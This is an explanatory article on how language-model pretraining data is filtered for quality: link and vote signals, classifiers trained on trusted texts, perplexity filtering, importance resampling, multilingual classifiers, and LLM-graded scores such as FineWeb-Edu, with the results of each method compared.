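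They could not explore how much scores vary between repeated runs, so some of the drop may be due to chance. Still, a filter that removes four-fifths of the text ought to produce a clear gain, and the best classifier in the same comparison did.

The result was probably poor partly because people link to pages for many reasons besides recommending the text. Home pages, shops and download pages get many links but contain little worth learning from. A careful explanation on a small site may get none. The benchmark also does not measure whether well-linked pages are more accurate.

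The replication data suggest that giving more weight to citations from much-cited papers, as PageRank would, does not help citation counts separate findings that replicate from findings that fail. Papers that cited a finding that failed to replicate had an average of 25.6 citations themselves, and papers that cited one that replicated had 23.7, a difference that chance could easily produce.

### Votes on Reddit

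In 2019, OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes. Reddit automatically counts one upvote from the person who posts the link, so two more readers could be enough to admit a page.

OpenAI did not release the collection, so Gururangan and colleagues analysed an open replica called OpenWebText. Its pages come from 311,000 web domains, but 1% of those domains supply 75% of the documents. These top domains average roughly 1,900 documents each, and the others about six. The BBC and the Guardian are the largest sources, with 1.5% each, and nearly all of the top ten are news organizations. The links tended to come from Reddit's busiest forums, such as those for politics and world news, where the voters were mostly young men.

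Such a collection is probably cleaner than a random sample of the web, because few people upvote spam or empty pages. But the concentration shows how strongly the votes favoured current news over other subjects. Reddit users can also vote on a link based on its headline, without opening it. Gururangan and colleagues cite research showing that widely shared material tends to provoke awe, anger or anxiety, none of which makes a page more accurate.

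Votes may be more informative when people vote on the text itself. On the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five, users answer questions in simple language and others vote on the posts. Li and colleagues trained their best classifier partly on high-scoring posts from this forum. They did not use votes to decide which web pages to keep, so a page could pass the filter without any votes.

### Combining approval with other records

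Eugene Garfield, founder of the Science Citation Index, held that citations reflect a paper's usefulness to those who cite it, not its quality. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* reports Garfield's view and argues that scientists choose references mainly to persuade their readers. On either account, a high citation count shows that a paper attracted attention, that other researchers found a use for it, and that it has had time to accumulate citations.

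Citations are still a good guide to which papers to check first. Many of the documents a crawl collects probably repeat the main claim of a paper with 5,000 citations, so finding an error there matters more than finding one in a paper nobody used. A builder could rank papers by citations within each field and year, remove the retracted ones, and label those with a failed replication.

Replication records are too sparse to use for selecting most papers. *Replication marketplaces would help science to become more self-correcting* describes replications as very rare, at least in the behavioural sciences. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* found 89 eligible clinical studies with more than 2,000 citations each, and only 24 had a replication that met its criteria. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, simulated studies with typical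 sample sizes and found that one original study and one replication often contain too little information for a definite conclusion. Labelling a paper "one failed attempt" is therefore safer than deleting it.

Expert forecasts could fill some of the gaps. In the programme that produced Tyner and colleagues' replications, human predictions collected by two methods were right 76% and 78% of the time, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*. That is far better than citation counts, but people must assess each claim.

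None of the three automated methods in the same programme predicted replication consistently, but newer systems have done somewhat better. The Center for Open Science's *predicting replicability challenge round 3 results* show that, in all three rounds of a prediction contest, the claims with the highest confidence scores replicated more often than those with the lowest, although the separation was weak in the first round.

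In an earlier attempt, researchers trained a model on the text of 388 replicated studies and used it to score more than 14,000 psychology papers. Mottelson and Kontogiorgos (2023) re-examined the model in *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers* and found duplicate papers in its training data. They also found that its scores correlated with writing style, which has no effect on whether a finding replicates.

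## Training a classifier on trusted texts

Catalogue records, citations and votes exist for only a small share of documents. A quality classifier extends these human judgements to the rest of the crawl.

### The algorithm

Training and using a quality classifier takes five steps:

1. Draw n documents from the trusted set and label them 1, then draw n documents from the crawl and label them 0.
2. Convert each document into a list of numbers.
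3. Fit a model that predicts the label from those numbers.
4. Use the model to give every document in the crawl a score between 0 and 1.
5. Keep the top-scoring share, such as 10%, and discard the rest.

The DataComp-LM team used about 200,000 documents with each label.

The simplest numbers for step 2 are counts of words and of pairs of neighbouring words. "The river rose" yields five items: "the", "river", "rose", "the river" and "river rose". Because the web contains so many different pairs, a program usually assigns each item to one of a fixed number of buckets, say 10,000, and counts the items in each bucket. Unrelated items sometimes share a bucket, which adds a little noise. fastText, a free program from Facebook, instead learns a short list of numbers for each word or pair and averages these lists over the document.

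A more compute-intensive option is an embedding, a list of numbers that a pretrained language model computes from the text. Documents with similar meanings get similar numbers. Nait Saada and colleagues used 384 numbers per document.

The model in step 3 is usually a logistic regression:

s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …))

Here z₁, z₂ and so on are the numbers for document x, while b and the w's are weights. Training adjusts the weights so that trusted examples score as close to 1 as possible and crawl examples score as close to 0 as possible. With word counts, words more frequent in the trusted set tend to get positive weights. The finished model only multiplies and adds, so it needs little compute per page and can score billions of pages.

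The documents labelled 0 are a random sample of the crawl that nobody checks, so they include good pages as well as junk, and may include copies of trusted documents. The classifier therefore learns to distinguish trusted text from typical web text rather than good text from bad.

### The ideal score

The score that a perfect classifier would give follows from the way training penalizes mistakes. Let T be the trusted set and C the crawl, and let p_T(x) and p_C(x) be the probabilities of drawing document x from each. The penalty is −log s for a trusted document and −log(1 − s) for a crawl document. With equal numbers of both, the average penalty from document x is proportional to

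−p_T(x) log s − p_C(x) log(1 − s)

This is smallest where its derivative with respect to s is zero, which happens when p_T(x)/s = p_C(x)/(1 − s). Solving for s gives

s(x) = p_T(x) / (p_T(x) + p_C(x))

Dividing the numerator and denominator by p_C(x) gives s = r/(r + 1), where r = p_T(x)/p_C(x). The score increases with r, so ranking documents by score is the same as ranking them by r. Training on unequal numbers of trusted and crawl documents changes the documents' scores but not their order.

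A score of 0.97 means that in an equal mixture of trusted and crawl documents, 97% of the documents with that score would come from the trusted set. This is different from a 97% chance that the page is good.

Suppose there are only three kinds of text, and the classifier can recognize each kind but can't tell documents of the same kind apart.

| Kind of text | Share of trusted set | Share of crawl | Ratio | Score |
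|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopaedic | 30% | 1% | 30 | 0.97 |
| News | 60% | 20% | 3 | 0.75 |
| Everything else | 10% | 79% | 0.13 | 0.11 |

A filter that keeps the top 1% of this crawl keeps only encyclopaedic text, although most of the trusted set is news. News scores lower because it is already common in the crawl. If the filter keeps the top 10%, the result is 10% encyclopaedic text and 90% news. No threshold reproduces the trusted set's mixture, because the filter keeps "everything else" only after it has kept all the news, and by then encyclopaedic text is less than 5% of the result.

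Real classifiers work from words or embeddings rather than labelled kinds, but Nait Saada and colleagues found the same effect. They used a classifier to sort its own trusted set into ten groups by score, then trained models on crawl text filtered with varying strictness. As the filter became stricter, the models got steadily better at predicting the top-scoring group and sharply worse at predicting the bottom-scoring group. This explains their finding, mentioned earlier, that strict filtering can make a model worse at predicting the trusted set as a whole. In the example above, a model trained on the top 1% would see no news, so it would probably do poorly on the 60% of the trusted set that is news.

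They argue that this side effect is useful because trusted texts that resemble the crawl are likely to be the weaker ones. As evidence, they built a trusted set large enough to train on and used it as the examples for a classifier that selected text. The model trained on the selected text reached 53.8% accuracy, compared with 50.1% for the model trained on the trusted set itself.

The large trusted set was itself the top 20% of the crawl according to an earlier classifier, and the selected text was the top 1% according to the new one. The experiment therefore mostly compares a strict filter with a loose one, and doesn't show that filtered web pages are better training data than edited books.

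### GPT-3's filter

The method became standard for language models after OpenAI used it for GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes a logistic regression on bucketed word counts, trained to distinguish WebText (pages that Reddit users had upvoted), Wikipedia and online books from unfiltered Common Crawl.

Their filter did not simply keep the top-scoring pages. For each page, a program drew a random number from a Pareto distribution, which produces many small values and a few large ones, and kept the page if the number exceeded 1 − s. A parameter, α, controls how rare the large values are. The chance of keeping a page with score s works out as

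P(keep) = (2 − s)^(−α)

With GPT-3's setting of α = 9, a page that scores 1 always gets in. The chance falls to 42% for a score of 0.9, 2.6% for 0.5, and 1 in 512 for 0. The randomness let in some pages unlike anything in the trusted set. The team chose 9 to match the scores the classifier gave WebText.

Filtering and removing duplicates reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes, or about 400 billion tokens. Brown and colleagues report, without giving figures, that the filter helped models predict other samples of text. They still used the curated sources more heavily, relative to their size, than the filtered crawl. The filtered crawl made up about four-fifths of the tokens collected but only 60% of those used in training. Training covered Wikipedia 3.4 times on average and less than half of the filtered crawl.

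Other developers copied the design, including the builders of Google's PaLM model and of the Pile, an open dataset, according to *DsDm* (2024), a paper on data selection. According to *The Pile* (2021), the dataset's builders trained a fastText classifier with an open replica of WebText as the trusted set. They chose α = 3 because it gave them the amount of text they needed. This kept 23.9% of the crawl pages, while α = 9 would have kept 6.0%.

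The lower setting made the filter much weaker. With α = 3, the random number exceeds 1 for 12.5% of the pages in the crawl sample, and those pages pass whatever their score. They account for more than half of the 23.9% that passed.

### Perplexity filtering

Another way to use a trusted set is to train a language model on it and measure how well that model predicts each web page. The usual measure is perplexity:

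perplexity(x) = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(wᵢ | the preceding words))

N is the number of tokens in the document, and the sum runs over all of them. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/200, the perplexity is 200. A low perplexity means the document resembles the text the model was trained on.

In *CCNet*, Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019) used Wikipedia to sort Common Crawl pages in 48 languages. For each language, they trained a simple model on Wikipedia to predict each token from the four before it. They then split the pages into three equal parts, called head, middle and tail, according to how well the model predicted them. Each language needed its own cut-offs, partly because the models were trained on very different amounts of text. The English model had over 40 times as much as the Gujarati one.

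Higher-ranked text was more useful for training. Word representations trained on the English head scored 77.9 on a test of analogies, those trained on the middle scored 74.2, and those trained on the tail scored 62.0. Wenzek and colleagues also trained language models in four languages on either Wikipedia or the head of the crawl, and tested whether the models could recognize that one sentence follows from another. The crawl models averaged 75.9 and the Wikipedia models 72.6. The largest gain was in Urdu, which has a small Wikipedia.

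Pages with unfamiliar vocabulary get worse perplexity scores even when they are sound. Conversational blog comments and specialist forums full of jargon ended up in the tail, so Wenzek and colleagues published the scores but did not delete the low-ranked pages. Formulaic text can also score too well, because it is easy to predict even when it contains little information.

More fundamentally, perplexity depends only on the trusted set, whereas a classifier's score also depends on how common each kind of text is in the crawl. In the worked example, an idealized score that used p_T alone would rank news first, because news is the most common kind of text in the trusted set. The top 1% would then be all news, whereas the classifier's top 1% was all encyclopaedic text.

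### Importance resampling

Importance resampling can select text with the same mixture as the trusted set. In *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling*, Xie, Santurkar and colleagues (2023) group words and word pairs into 10,000 buckets and estimate how often each bucket occurs in the trusted set and in the raw data. They weight each raw document by its probability under the trusted-set estimate divided by its probability under the raw-data estimate. Then they draw documents at random, without repeats, in proportion to their weights.

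The weight is the same ratio that a classifier ranks by, and it equals s/(1 − s), where s is an ideal classifier's score. A classifier filter keeps the documents with the highest ratios, while resampling gives every document a chance of being selected in proportion to its ratio.

In the worked example, the weights are 30, 3 and 0.127. Multiplying each weight by that kind of document's share of the crawl gives 30%, 60% and 10%, exactly the trusted set's mixture. But a selection with this mixture can't exceed about 3.3% of the crawl, because at that size it contains every encyclopaedic document, along with a tenth of the news and less than half a percent of everything else.

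The method takes little computation. Xie and colleagues selected 100 million documents from the Pile in 4.5 hours on one machine with 96 processor cores. They then selected text for eight specialized tasks, such as classifying biomedical abstracts or film reviews, and trained an existing language model further on it.

| Selection method | Average score on eight tasks |
|---|---|
| Importance resampling | 83.8 |
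| Classifier, keeping the top-scoring documents | 83.7 |
| Sources chosen by experts | 83.5 |
| Classifier with GPT-3's random rule | 82.9 |
| Random selection | 82.6 |

Resampling had almost no advantage here over a classifier that keeps the top-scoring documents, so most of its lead over GPT-3's method came from that method's randomness. Resampling did better in a test of general-purpose training with Wikipedia and books as the trusted set, where it beat both random selection and GPT-3's method by 2 to 2.5% on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. GPT-3's method did no better than random selection. Xie and colleagues suggest this may be because the Pile's builders had already applied that method.

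Resampling copies the mixture of the trusted set, including its faults, so a badly chosen set hurts the model's performance. When Xie and colleagues gave each task the text selected for the least suitable other task, scores fell by 6% on average and by 30% in the worst case. The method also matches only the features it counts, so a page with the right words and word pairs gets a high weight even if its argument makes no sense.

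Matching the trusted set more closely doesn't always improve benchmark results. Nait Saada and colleagues compared classifier filtering with a version of importance resampling that groups documents by topic. Resampling produced models that predicted the trusted texts better. It also gave better benchmark results when the trusted set was the benchmark's own questions, but the classifier did better on benchmarks when the trusted set was a general collection of instructions and answers.

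### Comparing methods and trusted sets

The DataComp-LM team's PageRank test was part of a larger comparison. With the same starting text, model size and core tasks, they also tried these filters:

| Filter | Core score |
|---|---|
| fastText classifier | 30.2 |
| A small language model's confidence in its top guesses | 29.2 |
| Perplexity | 29.0 |
| Asking a language model whether a document is useful | 28.6 |
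| No model-based filter | 27.5 |
| Linear classifier on embeddings | 27.2 |

The method that needed the least compute performed best, and the classifier with the more sophisticated input did no better than no filter. But the differences between the top methods are small, so chance may explain some of them, as with PageRank.

The two models were also trained on different texts. The fastText classifier was trained on OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers, and on the high-scoring Reddit explanations mentioned earlier. The perplexity model was trained on Wikipedia, books and scientific papers. Its lower score may therefore be due more to those texts than to the use of perplexity.

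A second experiment supports this suspicion. The team trained models with 7 billion parameters and changed only the trusted set, keeping the same fastText method and 10% retention rate. MMLU, in the last column, is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Trusted set | Core score | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes and Reddit explanations | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| GPT-3-like mix (Wikipedia, Reddit-linked pages, books) | 37.5 | 24.4 |
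| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| Reddit-linked pages | 34.7 | 25.0 |

The best and worst trusted sets differed by 6.3 points, while fastText and perplexity differed by 1.2 points in the smaller models. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, but they suggest the choice of examples matters more than the method.

OpenHermes is a synthetic dataset, written largely by language models. So the examples that worked best were not purely human, and the trusted sets that people had written scored at least 3.5 points lower. A builder who admitted only texts from before 2022 would have excluded OpenHermes, which dates from 2023. The classifier still selected pages from the ordinary web, but it learned which pages to select partly from machine-written answers.

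The score of 41.0 reflects the combined effect of OpenHermes and the Reddit posts, so it doesn't show that machines write better examples than people do. Both sources consist of direct answers to questions, as do most benchmarks, so the format may matter more than the author. The team also tested whether selecting text similar to instructions merely teaches a model earlier what it would learn anyway when developers train it to follow instructions. They found that the benefit survived that later training.

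### Other languages

A trusted set that works in English may have no good equivalent in other languages. AlOtaibi, Alyahya and colleagues (2025), in *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes*, trained three fastText classifiers for Arabic and tested them on a balanced sample of 52 pages that people had labelled good or bad. The classifier whose only trusted text was Wikipedia was right 53.9% of the time, and its scores imply that it found only 2 of the 26 good pages. Adding news articles and another Arabic web collection raised accuracy to 65.4%. The best classifier reached 90.4% using Wikipedia and FineWeb2, a collection of web text that had already gone through rule-based cleaning.

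That last figure makes the classifier look better than it was. The full test had 100 pages, half of them in the pre-extracted text that Common Crawl provides. On that half, the published scores imply that the best classifier accepted 25 pages, of which only three were good. Its ordinary examples had come from a different text extractor, so it had presumably never seen bad pages in this form. The classifier also made little difference to the trained model, whose average benchmark score rose from 34.03 to 34.29. Repeated runs on the project's final dataset had a standard deviation of 0.35, so chance could explain the gain.

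When a language has too few examples, a classifier can be trained in another language using a multilingual embedding, which gives a sentence and its translation similar numbers. Seto, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models*, trained a logistic regression on the DataComp-LM classifier's English examples and used it to select French, German and Chinese text. In French, selection raised the average benchmark score from 48.4 to 50.4 with one crawl collection and from 51.6 to 54.2 with another. This classifier also worked better than a fastText classifier trained on translated examples. However, most of these benchmarks are translated from English, which may favour text chosen for its resemblance to English examples.

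The language of a classifier's training examples seems to matter little. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) filtered French web text with several classifiers and trained a 1-billion-parameter model on each result. The model scored 39.5% without filtering and 40.9% with a classifier trained on French. It scored 41.5% with a classifier trained only on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic, and 40.6% with one trained on languages closely related to French, such as Spanish and Italian.

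Changing the random sample used to train a classifier can shift the French results by 0.8 points, so the Nordic classifier's lead over the French one could easily be chance. Surprisingly, though, the Nordic classifier did about as well as the French one without training on any French examples.

Turki and colleagues can't tell whether the classifiers detect something general about good writing or just the formatting of Wikipedia articles and instruction data. Their trusted examples also included questions from MMLU and INCLUDE, two of the benchmarks they tested the models on. The Nordic classifier's largest gain was on INCLUDE, from 38.7% to 45.4%. At least part of the improvement may therefore come from selecting pages that resemble the test questions.

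They also replaced the ordinary examples, which had been a random crawl sample. Such a sample is full of menus and spam, which are easy to tell from an encyclopaedia. The new examples were pages that an earlier classifier had ranked between the 50th and 75th percentiles, which tend to be fluent but uninformative. This changes p_C in the formula, so pages score higher for whatever separates trusted text from fluent filler. The French score rose from 40.9% to 41.7%, again about as much as results vary by chance.

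The newest work, *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues, 2026), covers over 100 languages by translating in the opposite direction. The researchers took a random 0.1% of the FineWeb2 text in its 100 largest languages, about 5 million documents, and had a language model translate it into English. They scored the translations with existing English classifiers, including DataComp-LM's, and trained a small network to predict those scores from embeddings of the original text. Models of up to 8 billion parameters trained on the top 10% of pages performed about as well as those trained on pages chosen by earlier multilingual filters. Even filtering with a version of the network trained only on English worked clearly better than using no model-based filter.

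One of these multilingual classifiers thus scores Urdu or Swahili text by a standard that began with OpenHermes and English-language Reddit posts. Sabolčec and colleagues found no harm to performance on tests of regional and cultural knowledge, but they evaluated the models they trained mainly in English and the 20 largest other languages. For languages ranked 21 to 100, they checked whether the classifiers scored machine-written encyclopaedia articles above ordinary web pages. Beyond the top 100, they compared the classifiers' scores with grades from three large language models.

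## Using a language model to grade documents

The classifiers in the previous section learned from examples, so nobody had to state what made those examples good. A builder can instead write down the criteria and have a large language model grade documents against them, but running such a model on a whole crawl costs too much. *LittleLearner* (2026), a project that limits models to elementary-school material, estimated that labelling the FineWeb-Edu dataset at the prices of Google's Gemini Flash would cost about $46 million, and FineWeb-Edu is less than a tenth of the text it came from.

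Builders therefore have a language model grade a sample of several hundred thousand documents, then train a small classifier to predict those grades and use it to score the rest. *propella-1* (2026) calls this the dominant approach to model-based filtering since 2024 and names it after FineWeb-Edu.

### FineWeb-Edu

FineWeb is a dataset of 15 trillion tokens of cleaned web text from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) gave 460,000 random pages from it to Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters. They told the model to grade each page's value for teaching at primary and grade-school level, adding a point for each criterion the page met, and to justify the total in up to 100 words.

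| Points | What the page offers | Share of pages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing of educational relevance | 12.1% |
| 1 | Some basic information, perhaps among advertisements | 56.6% |
| 2 | Educational content, but superficial or disorganized | 22.0% |
| 3 | A coherent introduction to concepts from school curricula | 7.3% |
| 4 | Something like a textbook chapter, with little irrelevant material | 1.7% |
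| 5 | Outstanding teaching material that is easy to follow | 0.3% |

The shares are from the documentation for Hugging Face's *FineWeb-Edu classifier* and are based on 46,867 graded test pages. Penedo and colleagues chose the limit to school-level material to stop the grader from favouring highly technical pages such as research paper abstracts.

For the second stage, they converted each page into an embedding and fitted a linear regression to predict the grade from it. They trained the regression on 410,000 of the graded pages and tested it on the other 50,000. Scoring all of FineWeb took 6,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s. They rounded each score to a whole number and kept pages that scored at least 3, which left 1.3 trillion tokens, just under 9% of FineWeb.

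Models with 1.71 billion parameters were trained on 350 billion tokens from either the educational selection or unfiltered FineWeb. The educational selection raised the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, from 33% to 37%, and the score on ARC, a school science test, from 46% to 57%. The gain was larger on ARC, which more closely resembles the material the grader was meant to select.

The selection made the model worse at predicting some other kinds of text. Its perplexity rose from 23.8 to 29.9 on Reddit posts and from 13.7 to 19.0 on Wikipedia articles about arts and entertainment. Its perplexity fell from 32.3 to 23.4 on research papers from one large archive, despite the instruction meant to keep such papers from dominating. Education and history took up more of the filtered dataset than of FineWeb, while business, entertainment and travel took up less.

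### How closely the small classifier copies the grades

The usual measure of agreement is the F1 score, which combines two rates. Precision is the share of accepted documents that the grader would also have accepted. Recall is the share of the documents acceptable to the grader that the classifier finds. The F1 score is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score is low if either precision or recall is low. If a quarter of all documents are good, a classifier that accepts everything has 100% recall but 25% precision, so its F1 score is 40%.

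*GAPERON* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025), a project that built French and English models, used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to label 500,000 documents as low, medium or high quality. The criteria were accuracy, clarity, coherence, grammar, depth and general usefulness. The project then trained a small classifier on the labels and tested it on 10,000 documents. The classifier labelled 2,630 of these "high", and Llama had given 1,930 of them the same label, for a precision of 73%. Llama had labelled 2,493 documents "high" in all, so the recall was 77% and the F1 score for that label was 75%. The reported F1 score for the whole classifier was 75.11%. It rarely confused the extremes, labelling 77 "low" documents "high" and 32 "high" documents "low".

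Penedo and colleagues report an F1 score of 82%, but this seems to be an average of the scores for kept and discarded pages. Discarded pages are easy to classify correctly because nine in ten pages belong in that group. For kept pages alone, the error counts in the documentation give a score of 68%. The classifier accepted 3,513 test pages, but Llama had graded 834 of them (24%) below 3. The classifier also rejected 1,660 of the 4,339 pages (38%) that Llama had graded 3 or higher.

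Most of these errors involve borderline pages. Llama had given 3 points to 1,540 of the 1,660 rejected pages, and 2 points to 764 of the 834 wrongly accepted ones. The classifier rejected only 18 of the 125 pages that Llama gave a 5, though it gave a 5 to just one of them itself. A dataset builder who wants only clearly good pages can accept these errors, but borderline pages make up a large share of those that pass a threshold of 3.

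The F1 score treats Llama's grades as correct, but some of them must be wrong. If Llama sometimes gives a 2 and sometimes a 3 to similar pages, a classifier trained on hundreds of thousands of grades will tend to average out the difference. But if Llama consistently overrates one kind of page, the classifier learns to overrate it too, and copying the mistake more closely raises its F1 score. The classifier also responds to style. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) found that rewording a text to resemble Wikipedia can raise its score.

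Small classifiers also process very little of a long document. Godey and colleagues cut each document after 512 tokens (about 380 words), as does the sample code for NVIDIA's *nemocurator-fineweb-nemotron-4-edu-classifier*, which uses the same embedding model as FineWeb-Edu. That is enough for many web pages, but it covers only about 6% of a 6,000-word paper and 0.4% of a 100,000-word book, probably the title page and part of the table of contents. The cut makes scoring fast, and Godey and colleagues needed only about 2,800 GPU hours for 6.5 billion English documents.

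Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025), a dataset of text from PDFs, uses classifiers that score the first 2,048 tokens of each document. For long documents, they also score the last 2,048 tokens, skip the text in between, and keep the higher of the two scores. This prevents a good report from being rejected for a dull cover page, but it also admits documents that are good at only one end.

### Comparing texts in pairs

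Deciding whether an essay deserves a 6 or a 7 is harder than deciding which of two essays is better. In *QuRating*, Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024) tested whether this is also true of language models. They ranked ten documents by writing style themselves, then had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, grade each one from 1 to 10 and, separately, compare every pair. The rank correlation with the human ranking was 0.79 for the comparisons and 0.61 for the grades, on a scale where identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. This is weak evidence because the test used only ten documents and one criterion, and Wettig and colleagues note that the gap will vary with the model and the prompt.

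For the full method, they asked GPT-3.5 which of two excerpts had the better writing style, which contained more facts and trivia, which had more educational value, and which required more expertise. It judged 250,000 pairs for each question. Because models tend to favor a text because of its position in the prompt, GPT-3.5 judged each pair in both orders, and its answers were averaged into a confidence score between 0 and 1.

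The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to derive ratings from contests, turns these comparisons into scores:

P(B beats A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_B − s_A))

Here s_A and s_B are the ratings of the two texts. Equal ratings give each text a 50% chance of winning, a lead of 1 gives the higher-rated text a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. In a chess league, ratings can be computed directly from the results because every player meets many others, but these excerpts came from 500,000 documents and most were compared with only one other. Wettig and colleagues therefore trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model to compute a rating from the text itself, adjusting it until the differences between ratings matched GPT-3.5's confidence. The trained model rates one text at a time, and its ratings predicted over 93% of the judgements on pairs it had not seen.

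They used the ratings to choose 30 billion tokens from a collection of 260 billion. They drew documents at random rather than taking only the top-rated ones, with a probability proportional to e^(s/τ), where s is the document's rating and τ controls how strongly the ratings count. They scaled the ratings to a standard deviation of 1 and got the best results with τ = 2. At that setting, a document rated two standard deviations above another is 2.7 times as likely to be picked on a given draw. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each selection.

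| How the 30 billion tokens were chosen | Average score on ten tasks |
|---|---|
| Educational value | 46.7 |
| Facts and trivia | 46.2 |
| Required expertise | 46.0 |
| Writing style | 45.0 |
| At random | 44.9 |
| Resemblance to books | 43.8 |
| Resemblance to Wikipedia | 42.9 |

A model trained on text selected for educational value scored almost as high on the benchmarks as one trained on 50% more randomly chosen text, which scored 46.8. Selecting for good writing style made no difference to the scores.

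In the last two rows, which used importance resampling, selecting text that resembled trusted human-written sets did worse than choosing at random. The comparison is somewhat unfair to those sets. Penedo and colleagues mention that the builders of an earlier version of this collection had already filtered its web pages with a classifier trained on Wikipedia, so a second filter of the same kind could improve the data less.

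Keeping only the top-rated educational documents gave the same average of 46.7, but the model's perplexity on ordinary text rose to 10.59, compared with 8.96 for random selection. With τ = 2, perplexity was 8.91.

The ratings reflected GPT-3.5's mistakes. Some pages rated highly for educational value were about schools and universities but taught nothing. English Wikipedia articles also tended to get higher ratings than those in other languages, although the prompt included an instruction to ignore language. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) applies the same method to several educational criteria separately. It also uses 512-token excerpts, and its main comparison of models uses about 200,000 pairs.

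### Combining several classifiers

*Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024), a dataset from the chip maker NVIDIA, uses three classifiers to find more good text than one would, because long training runs otherwise have to repeat it. For the first two, the researchers had a Mistral model and NVIDIA's own Nemotron-340B each grade the same 460,000 pages that Llama had graded for FineWeb-Edu, then trained a separate classifier on each set of grades. The third was the DataComp-LM classifier, which had learned from instructions and Reddit explanations.

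Scores from different classifiers are not comparable, so Su and colleagues converted each score to a rank from 0 to 19, with about 5% of documents at each rank. A document's final score is its highest rank, so a document with ranks of 4, 19 and 7 gets a 19 even though two of the three classifiers ranked it low.

They also checked whether the ranks corresponded to usefulness. For each rank, they took a partly trained 8-billion-parameter model and continued its training on 50 billion tokens, about a third of them from that rank. Models trained on ranks 12 to 17 performed similarly, so they merged those ranks into a single "medium" level.

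To compare the classifiers, they trained 8-billion-parameter models that differed only in the choice of web text. Each model was trained on 1 trillion tokens, 73% of them from the web.

| Classifier | Share of text rated high | MMLU (%) | Average of nine other tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (Llama's grades) | 8% | 55.4 | 59.0 |
| Mistral's grades | 9% | 53.2 | 58.1 |
| Nemotron's grades | 14% | 54.9 | 58.0 |
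| DataComp-LM (examples) | 11% | 56.0 | 58.4 |
| Last three combined | 25% | 56.4 | 59.4 |

The combination has the highest average only because of an odd result on Social IQA, a three-choice test of social common sense. The models in the Nemotron and DataComp-LM rows scored about 34% on it, close to guessing, while the others scored about 46%. Without that test, the DataComp-LM classifier has the highest average, at 61.5 to the combination's 61.1. I would therefore ignore the combination's small lead in accuracy. Its advantage is that it found more than twice as much text as the DataComp-LM classifier at about the same quality.

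It could do this because the classifiers disagree so much. In one crawl, the FineWeb-Edu and DataComp-LM classifiers together picked 11.4 million documents as high quality, but both picked only 10.1% of them.

### Changing the prompt, the grader or the unit

Small changes in a prompt can undo the benefit of grading. For FinePDFs, Hugging Face tried four prompts, each on about 300,000 samples. The original FineWeb-Edu prompt worked best. A rewritten version, which reserved the top score for expert-level material, selected text that was hardly better for training than unfiltered text, and stricter cut-offs made the results worse. Hugging Face suspects this happened because its benchmarks contain no expert-level questions. But the focus on expert-level material may not be the whole explanation. The rewritten prompt also asked the model to choose one of six descriptions instead of adding up points,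 a format that Penedo and colleagues had found less effective.

The choice of grader also affects the results. In the Nemotron-CC table, Mistral and Nemotron graded the same pages for the same property, and the resulting classifiers rated 9% and 14% of the text as high. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) compared graders for German web text and found that two models with about 30 billion parameters did worse on average than a 70-billion-parameter Llama, despite their extensive multilingual support.

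A grader can also judge single lines, so researchers can clean a page instead of discarding it. In one experiment, GPT-4o mini read 20,000 FineWeb documents and wrote a short label for every bad line. Researchers sorted the labels into nine categories and trained a small classifier to find such lines in 10 billion tokens. Small GPT-2 models trained on the cleaned text were more accurate on HellaSwag, the test of everyday continuations, and reached their performance targets with up to 25% less data.

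Much of the work in 2026 replaces the single educational score with several. *Repetition over Diversity* had Llama grade 500,000 German documents for coherence, information value and educational quality, and trained a classifier for each. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) did the same with 320,000 Hindi documents, graded for educational usefulness and toxicity. *propella-1* grades 18 properties per document and has over three billion published annotations. A builder can then choose which properties to filter on without grading the documents again.

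Others have used the original scale in new languages. In *From Data to Device*, Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues (2026) had a Mistral model grade 1.4 million German documents from 0 to 5, then trained 2.7-billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens at each threshold. A threshold of 1 was no better than no filtering, 2 clearly helped, and 3 discarded more text without further improvement. Sabolčec and colleagues tested how many training languages are needed for the FineWeb-Edu version of the multilingual classifiers described earlier, using 1-billion-parameter models and 100 billion tokens. Training the classifier on the top five or ten languages made little difference compared with English alone, and using every language in the test brought a slight gain.

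### Grades compared with a trusted set

A written prompt makes the standard explicit. Anyone can read the FineWeb-Edu criteria and object to them, whereas the standard implied by 200,000 example documents is hard to state. A builder can also change a prompt in minutes, as Penedo and colleagues did to steer the grader towards school material.

Grades separate documents into more levels than the two labels a trusted set provides. Gold and colleagues used grades to find German pages scoring between 1.5 and 2, just below their threshold, and had a model rewrite them. Models trained only on the rewritten text did about as well as models trained on pages that had passed the threshold.

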